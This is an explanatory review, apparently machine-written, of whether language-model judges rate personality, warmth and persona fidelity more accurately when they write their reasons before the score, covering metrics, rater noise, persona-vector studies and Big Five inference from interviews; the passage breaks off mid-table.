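# Whether reasoning before rating improves language-model judgments of personality and style

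## What does it mean for a language model to reason before it rates?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Companies and researchers also use them to rate texts. The model receives a text, a question about it and a scale, and returns a score. A model used this way is called a judge, and the literature often calls the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). People use judges mostly to save time and money. A judge can rate ten thousand chatbot replies for friendliness in an afternoon, which would take a person weeks.

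Some language-model judges give a score immediately, while others write out their reasons first, which is meant to bring the score closer to what people would give. Reasoning first plausibly helps with arithmetic, but it is less clear that it helps with judging warmth or charm, which human readers tend to notice without deliberating.

Judges of personality and style rate several different things. One is the personality of a text's writer or speaker, usually on the Big Five, which describes personality along five broad dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Psychologists usually measure where a person falls on each dimension with a questionnaire. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave judges transcripts of interviews with American adults about recent emotional and social experiences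 and asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each trait.

Trait expression is narrower. It is how strongly a text shows a trait, whoever or whatever produced it. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, had a judge score free-form answers this way. On their scale for one assertiveness question, a 1 describes a speaker who rarely states a view and willingly gives up control, and a 5 describes one who pushes others in a preferred direction and persists when they object.

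Persona fidelity is how well a reply fits the personality and manner assigned to the speaker. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) separate it from factual consistency in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, since a simulated character can get every detail of its biography right and still sound like someone else. A warm reply from a misanthropic character scores high on trait expression for warmth but low on persona fidelity. Tone and style ratings (how formal, funny or polite a text is) don't require an assigned character.

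### Four ways to ask for a score

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have just failed their driving test for the second time, and the chatbot replies, "Sorry, that's a rotten day. Plenty of good drivers needed three goes. Book the next one soon, while it's all fresh." A judge has to rate the warmth of this reply from 1 (cold) to 5 (very warm). The text given to the judge (the prompt) always contains the exchange and the scale. Only the end of the prompt and the judge's settings vary.

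| Procedure | How the prompt ends | What the judge writes, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | "Give a warmth score from 1 to 5. Output only the number." | 4 |
| Reasoning first | "Analyse how the reply responds to the person's feelings. Then give a warmth score from 1 to 5." | "It opens with sympathy and makes the failure seem ordinary, but turns to advice quickly. Score: 4" |
| Rating first | "Give a warmth score from 1 to 5. Then explain your score." | "Score: 4. It opens with sympathy and makes the failure seem ordinary, but turns to advice quickly." |
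| Thinking mode | Same ending as for direct rating, with the model's thinking setting switched on | A long reasoning trace, which the user may never see, then: 4 |

Real prompts are longer but have the same structure. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024) asked language models to rate how satisfied a user would be with a conversation. Their direct prompt is a short request for a number from 1 to 5, and one can also compute a score from the probabilities the model assigns to each number. Their reasoning-first prompt lists four things to analyse before the score: the user's goal, the user's feedback, the system's response and the system's feedback. Their rating-first prompt asks for the number, then a brief explanation that cites specific parts of the dialogue. Other authors call reasoning first "chain-of-thought" or "analysis-first" judging.

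With reasoning first, the user requests an analysis in the prompt and often specifies its headings. In thinking mode, the model instead produces a long reasoning trace before any answer because it was trained to, regardless of the prompt, and the user can often turn this mode on or off.

The order of writing matters because of how a language model computes. The probability of a text is a product of the probabilities of its pieces, each conditional on the pieces to its left. For three pieces:

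p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

On the right-hand side, x₁ does not depend on x₃. In the rating-first row of the table, the judge has already written the "4" when it starts to explain it, so the explanation cannot change it. The rationale (the reasons a judge writes for its score, before or after it) can influence the score only if it comes first. However, the request for an explanation is in the prompt, before the score, so a rating-first judge may still give a different number from a direct-rating judge. Any such difference comes from the request, not the reasons. Swapping the order of score and reasons can also change ratings.

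So the labels in published work are less dependable than they look. Li and colleagues compare a plain prompt with one they call "CoT" (chain of thought). The CoT prompt instructs the judge to consider how the reply frames the task, its stance towards the other person, and its linguistic style, and then to output only a single integer. In the terms above, that is a direct rating with a longer prompt, and any gain comes from better instructions. Zhang and colleagues instruct the judge to analyse briefly before picking a score, but their structured output lists the score before the evidence and reasoning. A judge that goes straight to that output rates first, despite the instruction.

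A model with thinking mode on reasons at length before it answers, even when told to output only a number. On such a model, an experiment comparing "direct" with "reasoning first" tests some reasoning against more reasoning, so a null result is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

### What counts as an improvement

Suppose a team runs two of these procedures on the same six replies, each of which also has a human warmth score. Procedure A scores every reply exactly one point below the human score. Procedure B gives only 3s and 4s.

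| | Scores for the six replies | Correlation (r) | Ranking accuracy (AUC) | Average error | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | | | | |
| A | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.29 |
| B | 4, 3, 3, 4, 3, 4 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Pearson's correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. It doesn't depend on the average level of either set, so A's constant harshness doesn't lower it. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well scores separate two groups. If the three replies that the human scored 4 or 5 count as warm and the other three as not warm, AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn warm reply gets a higher score than a randomly drawn reply from the other group, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. In persona work, the two groups are in-character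 and out-of-character replies.

Average error is the mean distance from the human score, in points on the scale. Cohen's kappa asks how often the two scores match exactly, beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of matches and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. A never matches the human's score, while chance would produce 22% matches, so its kappa is below zero. B matches the human on three of six replies, against 33% expected by chance, so its kappa is (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.25.

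Which judge is better depends on the task. A ranks chatbots from warmest to coldest perfectly, while B is close to useless for ranking them. But in a filter that blocks every reply with a score under 3, A blocks three replies where the human would block one. This matters when comparing direct rating with reasoning first, because written reasons might make a judge harsher or kinder across the board. A uniform score shift (a change in the average score with the texts unchanged) doesn't affect correlation or AUC and shows up only in average error and kappa.

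The same divergence appears in real judges. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 judges of factual accuracy in *Judge's Verdict*. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with the human average, but only 27 also agreed with individual annotators as well as those annotators agreed with one another. The paper also describes a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 points too low throughout and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. Zhu and colleagues found B's pattern in personality ratings. One of their judges, a DeepSeek model, had the lowest average error on several questionnaire items, about 1.2 points, but its correlations with people's own answers were often near zero or negative. Its scores bunched in the lower middle of the scale, which kept its errors small but barely distinguished one person from another.

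Some researchers therefore add measures that fall between these. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning in German law, reports correlations and average error alongside a kappa computed only on pass or fail, since a judge's grades can correlate closely with human grades and still fall on the wrong side of the pass mark. Zhang and colleagues report Lin's concordance coefficient, which is similar to r but also penalises a shifted or compressed scale. In one of their collections of ordinary chatbot conversations, judged answers correlated at 0.67 with the simulated persona's own questionnaire scores, but the concordance was 0.49.

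A judge can score texts consistently over repeated runs and still be inaccurate. The usual measure of consistency is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between texts rather than from rerunning the judge. Zhu and colleagues ran one model three times and got ICCs between 0.81 and 1.00 for the five traits, but none of their judges' trait scores correlated with self-report above 0.30, and kappa stayed below 0.10. Consistency is still worth having, but raising the ICC alone does not make a judge more accurate.

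### Self-report, human raters and constructed labels

Each measure of accuracy compares the judge with a reference standard, and "human judgment" can mean quite different things. A given study uses one of three standards.

Zhu and colleagues collected self-reports by having participants fill in the BFI-10, a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, in the same session as the interview. A strong match with self-report would show that a judge can recover from a text how the writer sees themselves in general. A weak match shows much less, because people who meet the writer do not recover it very well either. In *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews*, observers' ratings of 55 people in a mock job interview correlated with self-report at 0.41 for extraversion and 0.33 for agreeableness. Correlations for the study's other four traits were not significant after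 correction for multiple tests. The questionnaire covers how someone typically behaves, but the observers saw only one short task. Agreement is somewhat higher with longer acquaintance. In *The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, self-reports correlated with colleagues' ratings at 0.53 for extraversion and 0.38 for agreeableness. Earlier work reviewed in *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* found more agreement on visible traits such as extraversion, and found that peers agreed with each other more than with the person they rated.

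Human raters read the same text as the judge and score it on the same scale. Their scores are the natural standard for warmth, tone or trait expression, since the chatbot's maker cares whether readers find its replies warm. However, their scores cannot show what the writer is really like, and raters disagree with one another.

Labels by construction come from how researchers built the data. Li and colleagues start with replies that each express one assigned trait, such as high agreeableness. They keep the reply, change the profile to low agreeableness, and count the new pair as out of character. This yields hundreds of thousands of labelled examples without human raters, but a reader might not notice the mismatch. In their harder set, the new profile has a different trait at the same level. One reply, which opens with the speaker overwhelmed with gratitude, is labelled right for a highly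 agreeable character and wrong for a highly neurotic one. But the neurotic profile describes someone emotionally sensitive, so a reader could fairly accept the reply from either character. When three graduate students rated a sample, their scores put the in-character reply above all the alternatives in 98% of groups from the easy set and 75% from the hard one. A judge that reached 90% on the hard set would therefore match the constructed labels more often than people do.

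### The ceiling set by noisy ratings

Disagreement among raters limits how well any judge can appear to do. If the reference scores contain random error, even a judge with perfect insight will miss them, because nobody can predict the error. Test theory has a formula for this, known as attenuation:

measured r = true r × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the reference)

Reliability is the expected correlation between two independent sets of ratings of the same kind, and it ranges from 0 to 1. For a perfect judge, the true r and the judge's reliability are both 1, so the ceiling on its observed correlation with the reference is √(reliability of the reference).

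*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) covers a related task, in which 80 people rated the fluency of second-language speakers. The reliability of a single rater was 0.371, so a perfect judge checked against one such rater could reach a correlation of at most √0.371 = 0.61. Averaging several raters raises this ceiling. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *SCRIBE* (2026) applies to ratings of meaning, gives the reliability of the mean of n raters as nR / (1 + (n − 1)R), where R is the reliability of one rater. The mean of three fluency raters would have a reliability of 0.64 and a ceiling of 0.80, and the mean of all 80 has a reliability of 0.979 and a ceiling of 0.99. Few studies can use that many raters. *SCRIBE* estimates that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item for meanings out of context and 25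 to 29 in context.

Fluency may be unusually hard for raters to agree on, but interpretive qualities are nearly as hard. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single human raters had reliabilities between 0.49 and 0.55, which limits a model's correlation with one rater to roughly 0.70 to 0.74.

A correlation of 0.55 is therefore rather good when the limit is 0.61, since it is about 90% of the maximum, though it would be mediocre if the limit were 1. It also leaves little room for written reasons to help. A rise to 0.58 would close half of the remaining gap, and a study with a few hundred texts could easily miss it. Averaging more raters per text is often a cheaper way to detect an effect of reasoning than adding texts.

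The formula corrects only for random error. If the raters all give extra warmth points to longer replies, this shared bias makes them agree more, which raises their reliability, and the reference includes the bias as if it were true warmth. A judge that also favors longer replies will then appear accurate.

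## How well does a judge do that gives only a number?

Asking a judge to write out its reasons is worthwhile only if it then rates better than a judge that gives its score immediately. Much of the evidence about judges that give only a number comes from research on persona vectors, where researchers need trait scores for thousands of replies and often ask for the score alone.

A persona vector is a direction inside a language model that corresponds to a trait such as humour or malice. As a model processes text, it turns each piece into a long list of numbers, its activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), had a model answer the same questions under instructions that call for a trait and under instructions that suppress it. The vector is the difference between the averages:

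v = (mean activations of replies that show the trait) − (mean activations of replies that suppress it)

Researchers can then steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it writes, which makes its replies show more of the trait, or by subtracting one, which makes them show less. They use a judge to measure how much steering changed the replies. Before computing v, they often also use a judge to discard replies that failed to show the requested trait.

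*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt. It defines the trait in a few sentences (humour, for example, is playful or witty language such as jokes, puns and wordplay), gives the question and the reply, and sets a scale from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (trait strongly present). It ends with "Don't say anything else, just the number." A separate prompt of the same kind covers coherence, meaning whether the reply makes sense at all.

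A judge that gives only a number saves a lot of text when there are many replies to rate. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) generated 150 replies for each end of about 400 trait scales under three ways of prompting, or roughly 360,000 replies. Even a 50-word rationale for each would add about 18 million words.

### Averaging over the possible scores

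A judge that outputs one whole number discards information. Before it writes a score, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, including each number on the scale. The probability-weighted score averages the numbers using those probabilities:

score = Σ s · p(s) / Σ p(s)

Here s runs over the scores on the scale and p(s) is the probability of the model writing s. The denominator corrects for any probability that went to text other than a score. Suppose a judge rates the warmth of two replies from 1 to 5:

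| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Probability-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 4 | 3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.20 = 3.85 |
| Reply B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 4 | 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.15 |

A judge that always writes its most likely score gives both replies a 4. The weighted score puts B ahead, because the judge leaned towards 5 for B and towards 3 for A. Averaging many answers from the judge would give approximately the same scores, but would take longer. With 20 answers per reply, each average would have a standard error of about 0.16, and A would come out ahead of B about one time in ten.

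The idea of using the probabilities of a judge's possible ratings goes back to G-Eval (2023), a method for rating machine-written text such as summaries. Persona-vector studies apply it to the 0–100 scale. Izawa and colleagues take the 20 most likely next pieces of text, keep those that are whole numbers from 0 to 100, and average them, weighted by probability. This works because OpenAI's models write each of these numbers as a single piece. A model that writes 85 as an 8 and then a 5 would need a more complicated calculation, and some companies don't reveal the probabilities. PRISM, a method for judging persona fidelity, also uses the probabilities of labels.

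A weighted score in the middle of the scale is ambiguous. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and a judge that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both produce 3.00, though only the first rates the reply as moderately warm. Weighting also helps only when the judge spreads its probability over more than one number. Writing a rationale first can put nearly all the probability on one number (spread collapse), and averaging then adds little.

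### Four checks against human readers

Four studies from 2026 compared number-only judges with people. The main judge in all four was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It has no thinking mode, so when it gives only a number, it does so without reasoning first.

In three of the studies, the prompts show that the judge wrote no reasons. Izawa and colleagues asked for only a number from 0 to 100, as did Geng and colleagues, and Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, asked for a single number from 1 to 5. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted their prompts from *Persona Vectors*, so their judge probably gave only a number too. The scores they print for individual texts, such as 90.1 for one malicious reply, have decimals, as probability-weighted scores would.

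| Study | Judge's output | Texts that people rated | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izawa and colleagues | Number only, 0–100 | 60 pairs, with one text scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30 | 3 | Raters agreed with the judge in 92.8% of choices |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Probably number only, 0–100 | Pairs, with one text scored above 70 and the other below 20 | 2 | 91% for each rater |
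| Feng and colleagues | Number only, 1–5 | 200 replies at four steering strengths | 3 experts | Average correlation of 0.91 with the experts' mean |
| Geng and colleagues | Number only, 0–100 | 100 replies, including middling ones | 4 | 73% agreement, against 76% between raters |

These figures are much higher than Zhu and colleagues' correlations with self-report, probably in large part because the raters here read the same text as the judge.

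### Why pairs from opposite ends are easy

Izawa and colleagues tested the judge on ten pairs of replies for each of six traits. In each pair, the judge had scored one reply above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. Three annotators, none of them native English speakers, saw each pair in random order and picked the reply that showed more of the trait. They agreed with the judge in 167 of 180 choices. Agreement ranged from 86.7% for "evil" to 100% for "passionate".

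A mediocre judge would also pass this test. Suppose that a judge's errors on each text are random, with a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100. The chance that it has ordered two texts correctly is then roughly

Φ(gap between the scores / (20 × √2))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. For scores of 85 and 20, the gap is 65 and the chance is 99%. For scores of 55 and 45, it is 64%, not far above a coin toss. Agreement of 92.8% on extreme pairs is therefore compatible with quite large errors elsewhere on the scale. In fact it is a little lower than one might expect, since in about one choice in fourteen the annotator preferred the reply that the judge had put near the bottom. Some of those cases may be mistakes by the annotators.

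Surface features could also help both sides at the extremes. Izawa and colleagues' instructions for writing passionate replies allow exclamation points and rallying phrases, while the matching neutral instructions forbid them. If the replies follow those instructions, one could sort many of the pairs by punctuation alone.

Because the researchers chose pairs by the judge's scores, a reply that readers find malicious but the judge scores at 50 never enters the test. The test can therefore reveal false alarms at the extremes but not traits the judge overlooked. In AUC terms, it measures how well the judge separates two groups with the replies in between left out.

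Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the same design, with a gap of at least 50 points. They studied when persona vectors form during a model's initial training, so their texts include short and often clumsy continuations from partly trained models. Their two raters agreed with the judge on 109 of 120 pairs and 173 of 190. Agreement was lowest for humour, at 87% and 86%, and was between 93% and 97% for malice and rudeness. Humour reached 96.7% in Izawa and colleagues' test, but that test included only texts the judge had scored at least 80 for coherence, which may have made the jokes easier to recognise.

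Dropping incoherent texts also hides some odd scores. Izawa and colleagues print a reply about recycling that strong steering had reduced to little more than the word "like" repeated. The judge gave it 2.2 for coherence but 68.8 for humour. The judge may simply have been following its prompt, which tells it to consider only the trait, and there are no human ratings to show whether anyone would find the text funny. Still, a researcher using only the humour score would rank this reply above many mild but real jokes.

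### What the graded samples show

Feng and colleagues' check covers more of the scale. They adapted questions from a Big Five questionnaire into everyday scenarios and had a model answer them while they steered it towards one of ten trait poles, such as outgoing or solitary. For each pole they took five questions at four steering strengths, from suppressed to strongly amplified. Three experts with doctorates and a background in personality psychology then rated the 200 replies from 1 to 5, without knowing the steering strength or the judge's score. The judge's correlation with the experts' average ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 across the ten poles. The judge's average score was 3.28 and the experts' was 3.29, so there was almost no overall shift either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the same prompt, also had an average correlation of 0.91.

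This is the strongest evidence for number-only judges among the four studies, but the correlation depends on how widely the texts vary. Suppose that the judge's score is the experts' average plus random error. Then

r = S / √(S² + E²)

where S is the spread of the experts' scores and E is the spread of the error. A correlation of 0.91 implies that E is about 0.46 times S. If someone now keeps only texts from a narrower band, with a third of the original spread, the judge makes the same errors but r falls to 0.59. Ordinary chatbot replies that nobody has steered probably vary less than Feng and colleagues' sample, so one shouldn't expect 0.91 on them.

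The paper's results give some idea of how much this matters. Steering barely changed how self-interested the replies were (from 4.8 to 20.8 on a separate 0–100 scale) and changed dependability only modestly, because the model was already highly dependable without steering. These two poles have the lowest correlations, 0.89 and 0.88. Scores for outgoingness ranged from 23.2 to 97.7, and that pole has the highest correlation, 0.94. The pattern fits the formula, but the drop is small, which favors the number-only judge. However, each correlation rests on only 20 replies, and a true value anywhere from about 0.78 to 0.96 could easily produce an observed 0.91. The 0–100 scores also come from different questions and a different prompt, so the expert ratings support them only indirectly.

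Geng and colleagues tested the middle of the scale most directly. Their scale has a trait at each end, such as joyful and miserable, and 50 means that the reply shows neither clearly. They needed the judge only as a coarse filter, to keep replies above 70 or below 30. For the human check, they drew 100 replies from ten scales, in proportion to how often the judge had put replies in the intended end, the middle or the wrong end. They included at least one reply from the wrong end of each scale. Four annotators, colleagues and acquaintances of the researchers, chose one end, the other, or "hard to say".

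The judge agreed with the annotators on 73% of replies, and they agreed with one another on 76%. Among the replies that the judge scored confidently enough to pass its filter, the annotators' most common answer matched the intended trait in 79% of cases, was ambiguous in 15% and was the opposite trait in 6%. The same model did much better on extreme pairs, scoring 92.8%.

The judge is within three points of the 76% rate at which one annotator matches another, but a better judge could exceed that rate because each annotator has quirks of their own. A judge that always gave the most common of the four votes would match an individual annotator in 82% to 88% of cases, depending on how the votes split. That is 9 to 15 percentage points higher than the current judge, and written reasons might supply some of that gain.

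### The missing comparison

The four checks show how well a number-only judge does, mostly on texts where the answer is fairly obvious. None of them had the judge score the same texts with and without written reasons, so they can't show whether giving reasons would have helped on the less obvious texts.

For a different benchmark, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o explain its view in no more than 30 words before rating a reply from 1 to 5, but they did not check those ratings against the experts. They also had GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same steered replies from 0 to 100. The average scores for each trait and steering strength never differed by more than 3.4 points between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers by default, so this suggests that a reasoning trace doesn't shift average scores much on such texts. This is weak evidence, because the judges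 differ in far more than whether they reason, and similar averages can hide disagreement about individual replies. Scoring the 200 expert-rated replies again with the 30-word prompt, on the same model, would test directly whether reasoning first helps on that sample, though with the baseline already at 0.91 there would be little room for an improvement to show.

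## Does reasoning first help in reading a person's traits from their text?

Researchers have compared ratings with and without written reasons on a harder task than scoring steered replies. The judge infers a person's Big Five traits from something that person wrote or said. The reference standard is usually a questionnaire the person filled in.

### Interviews scored both ways

Zhu and colleagues made the comparison on unusually lifelike texts, 555 interviews from studies of how adults adjust to events such as illness or stress at work. Of the participants, 518 had valid BFI-10 scores. The transcripts average almost 3,000 words. In one, a firefighter talks about a stressful first big fire as a new lieutenant and a baby delivered at three or four in the morning. A judge has to infer from accounts like this how conscientious or neurotic the speakers would rate themselves.

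GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B each scored the transcripts from 1 to 5 on every trait. According to the methods section, the direct prompt asked for the scores immediately, while the reasoning-first prompt asked the model to identify cues in the language, consider what they implied, and then choose a score.

Reasoning first improved neither the correlations nor the errors. The highest trait correlation with self-report, 0.25 for conscientiousness, came from GPT-4.1 Mini's direct ratings. In a follow-up on the same 518 interviews, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, give this judge's correlations for both prompts:

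| Trait | Direct rating | Reasoning first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.020 | 0.051 | +0.031 |
| Agreeableness | 0.132 | 0.133 | +0.001 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.250 | 0.236 | −0.014 |
| Extraversion | 0.041 | 0.005 | −0.036 |
| Neuroticism | 0.065 | −0.009 | −0.074 |

With 518 people, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.044, so only conscientiousness and agreeableness are clearly above zero. A sizeable gain, such as one from 0.25 to 0.35, would probably have shown up. Both papers give 0.25 for conscientiousness, which suggests they report the same scores, so the follow-up is probably not an independent confirmation.

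When Zhu and colleagues sorted all scores into low, moderate and high, reasoning first made Llama's distribution somewhat more balanced but barely changed those of the other two judges. Llama did not become more accurate, though. On agreeableness, the share of people it placed in the right category fell from 22% to 14%, although 89% of its reasoning-first scores were within one category of the right one. A judge that always answers "moderate" is never more than one category off, so these figures are consistent with reasoning having pulled Llama's scores towards the middle.

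The high consistency mentioned earlier rests on only 50 participants and describes the average of the three runs, which is more reliable than a single run. Turning the Spearman–Brown formula around gives the reliability of one run:

R₁ = R₃ / (3 − 2R₃)

For agreeableness, an ICC of 0.81 becomes 0.59 for a single run. A run with that reliability could still reach a correlation of √0.59 = 0.77 with an error-free reference, so noise between runs explains little of why the correlation is only 0.13. The judge rates a transcript similarly each time, but its ratings have little relation to the speaker's questionnaire answers.

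### Was the direct rating free of reasoning?

The comparison can only detect an effect of reasoning if the direct condition contains none, but the prompts that Zhu and colleagues print ask for reasoning in both conditions. The direct-rating prompt, which they call "zero-shot", instructs the judge to summarise the emotional tone, identify linguistic cues and justify its scores in two or three sentences. The "chain-of-thought" prompt lists the same three steps almost word for word. If the judges received these prompts, both conditions called for reasoning first, and a null result was nearly inevitable.

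Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues print a different direct prompt, which asks only for the five scores. The table in the earlier paper may contain a copying error. But if both papers report the same scores, at most one of the two printed prompts produced them, and it's unclear which.

The DeepSeek judge probably reasoned in both conditions, whatever the prompt, because DeepSeek trained its R1-Distill models to imitate a larger model's reasoning traces. GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.3 have no thinking mode, so they would have rated directly if the prompt was the same as in the follow-up.

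The paper is also inconsistent about which way the judges' scores were biased. In the abstract and the results for the five traits, the judges give too many moderate and high scores, but in the results for the ten questionnaire items they give too many low ones. The discussion describes a "central tendency bias", which would mean too many moderate scores, but then says the judges avoided moderate scores and favoured the extremes.

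Some of this may reflect a real difference between items and traits. The categories may also contribute, because a judge's score counted as high at 3.5 or above, but a person's own answer only at 4 or above. A judge that gave everyone 3.5 would therefore seem to rate everyone high. The correlations do not depend on these categories, so they are more reliable than any claim about whether reasoning raised or lowered the scores, including the claim of better balance for Llama.

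### How much of a self-report is in the text?

Writing out reasons can't recover information that a transcript doesn't contain, and these transcripts seem to contain little about the speakers' questionnaire answers. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues also trained several models on the interviews to predict the scores, and the best of about 40 correlations was 0.255, for openness. This isn't conclusive, because the models had only a few hundred transcripts to learn from, but it suggests that poor prompting isn't the only reason for the judges' weak results.

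The amount of text mattered more than the prompt. When Zhu and colleagues gave a judge only the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations were below 0.06. With the first 1,000 words, they rose to 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness. The full transcripts did no better.

The kind of text matters too. In a study by Peters and colleagues, reviewed in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025), 600 Americans talked to GPT-4 and filled in a 60-item questionnaire. Trait scores inferred from the conversations correlated with the questionnaire at about 0.45 on average when the chatbot's role was to assess the user's personality, and results were worst when it acted as a neutral assistant. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), scores from a guided conversation correlated with a 50-item questionnaire at between 0.38 and 0.58. When an interviewer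 asks people about their habits and feelings, their answers are close to a second self-report, which makes them easier to match to the questionnaire. Longer questionnaires also contain less random error than the BFI-10, which has only two questions per trait.

A low correlation with self-report needn't mean that a judge reads worse than a person would. In a test from *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025), 49 students and ChatGPT 3.5 assessed people's traits from a limited number of statements. The students agreed with one another in 43% of cases on average, and ChatGPT agreed with them in 45%. But ChatGPT's assessments matched the writers' own questionnaire scores only 55% of the time.

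The students themselves agreed very little with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This much noise limits any judge to low agreement with a single student.

People sometimes predict self-reported traits better than language models do. In another study that Di Cursi and colleagues review, Derner and colleagues collected four short texts from each of 155 Czech participants. Outside raters and the participants' partners both predicted the self-reports better than GPT-4 did. The partners knew the participants, but the outside raters' advantage suggests that the texts contained information GPT-4 missed.

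### Gains with an older model

Two studies from 2023 reported that prompts with intermediate steps helped. Both asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, for a category instead of a score.

In *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT label each Big Five trait as low or high from stream-of-consciousness essays by psychology students (the *Essays* dataset) and from tweets (the PAN dataset). The reference labels came from questionnaires. The reasoning-first prompt added "Let's think step by step" to the end of the direct prompt. Three further versions also told the model to analyse the text at the word, sentence or document level.

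| Prompt | Accuracy on *Essays* | Accuracy on PAN |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 57.4% | 57.3% |
| Step by step | 57.8% | 60.7% |
| Step by step, word level | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| Step by step, sentence level | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| Step by step, document level | 58.3% | 59.3% |

These gains are small in absolute numbers. The *Essays* test set has 248 texts and five traits, or 1,240 decisions, and the plain step-by-step prompt got five more right. The PAN test set has only 30 people, or 150 decisions, and the same prompt also got five more right. The sentence-level version did best on PAN, with eight more right. The best level differed between the two datasets, so the ranking of levels could easily be due to chance.

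The order of writing also casts doubt on what the reasons contributed. Ji and colleagues print a sample answer in which the model writes "Openness: High" and then gives its reason in brackets, and it does the same for the other four traits. Because each rating comes before its reason, the reason for the openness label could only have influenced the later labels.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *PsyCoT*, reported larger gains from a different procedure. The model reads a text and rates its writer from 1 to 5 on one questionnaire item at a time, such as whether the writer worries a lot. After the last item for a trait, it classifies the writer as high or low on that trait. They compared this procedure with direct rating and the step-by-step prompt on *Essays* and on a Kaggle dataset of forum posts whose writers had stated their Myers-Briggs type, which places a person in one of two categories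 on each of four dimensions.

| Procedure | *Essays*: accuracy | *Essays*: macro-F1 | Kaggle: accuracy | Kaggle: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 58.7% | 54.2 | 55.6% | 54.6 |
| Step by step | 57.6% | 53.1 | 72.5% | 61.1 |
| PsyCoT | 59.6% | 58.4 | 74.0% | 65.2 |

F1 measures how well a judge handles one label. It is 2C / (2C + E), where C is the number of people who correctly received the label and E is the number who wrongly received it or should have received it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all the labels, so a judge can't get a high value by always choosing the most common label.

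Despite its name, PsyCoT involves no written reasoning. Each question ends with an instruction not to explain the score, so the judge writes only numbers before it decides. What it adds is the content of the questionnaire: 44 statements by psychologists that spell out what each trait looks like in behaviour, along with a note on which statements count against the trait. It also has the judge consider them one by one. (How well this works as a general recipe is a question about the form of reasoning.)

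Tests of the procedure's parts on *Essays* suggest that the questionnaire's content matters most. Macro-F1 was 54.7 with a ten-item questionnaire, hardly above direct rating, and 57.4 with 20 items. Asking for all 44 ratings at once gave 56.0. The essay writers had filled in the same 44-item questionnaire themselves. Using the same questions is a sensible way to predict a self-report, but it may help less when the goal is to match a reader's impression.

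Neuroticism was an exception, with macro-F1 falling from 60.0 to 56.6. The essays contain a lot of negative emotion, and Yang and colleagues think this led the model to agree too readily with statements such as "The author worries a lot." The interviews in Zhu, Jin and Coifman's study might mislead a judge in the same way, because everyone answers questions about difficult experiences.

The step-by-step prompt raised accuracy on Kaggle by 17 percentage points, the largest gain from reasoning first in any of these studies. Much of the gain came from the sensing–intuition dimension, where accuracy on 200 people rose from 47.0% to 83.5%. The macro-F1 values can be used to work out what changed, because with two labels each error counts against the F1 score of both.

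| Prompt | Errors | Correct, common type | Correct, rare type | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 106 | 71 | 23 | 43.8 |
| Step by step | 33 | 163 | 4 | 55.2 |

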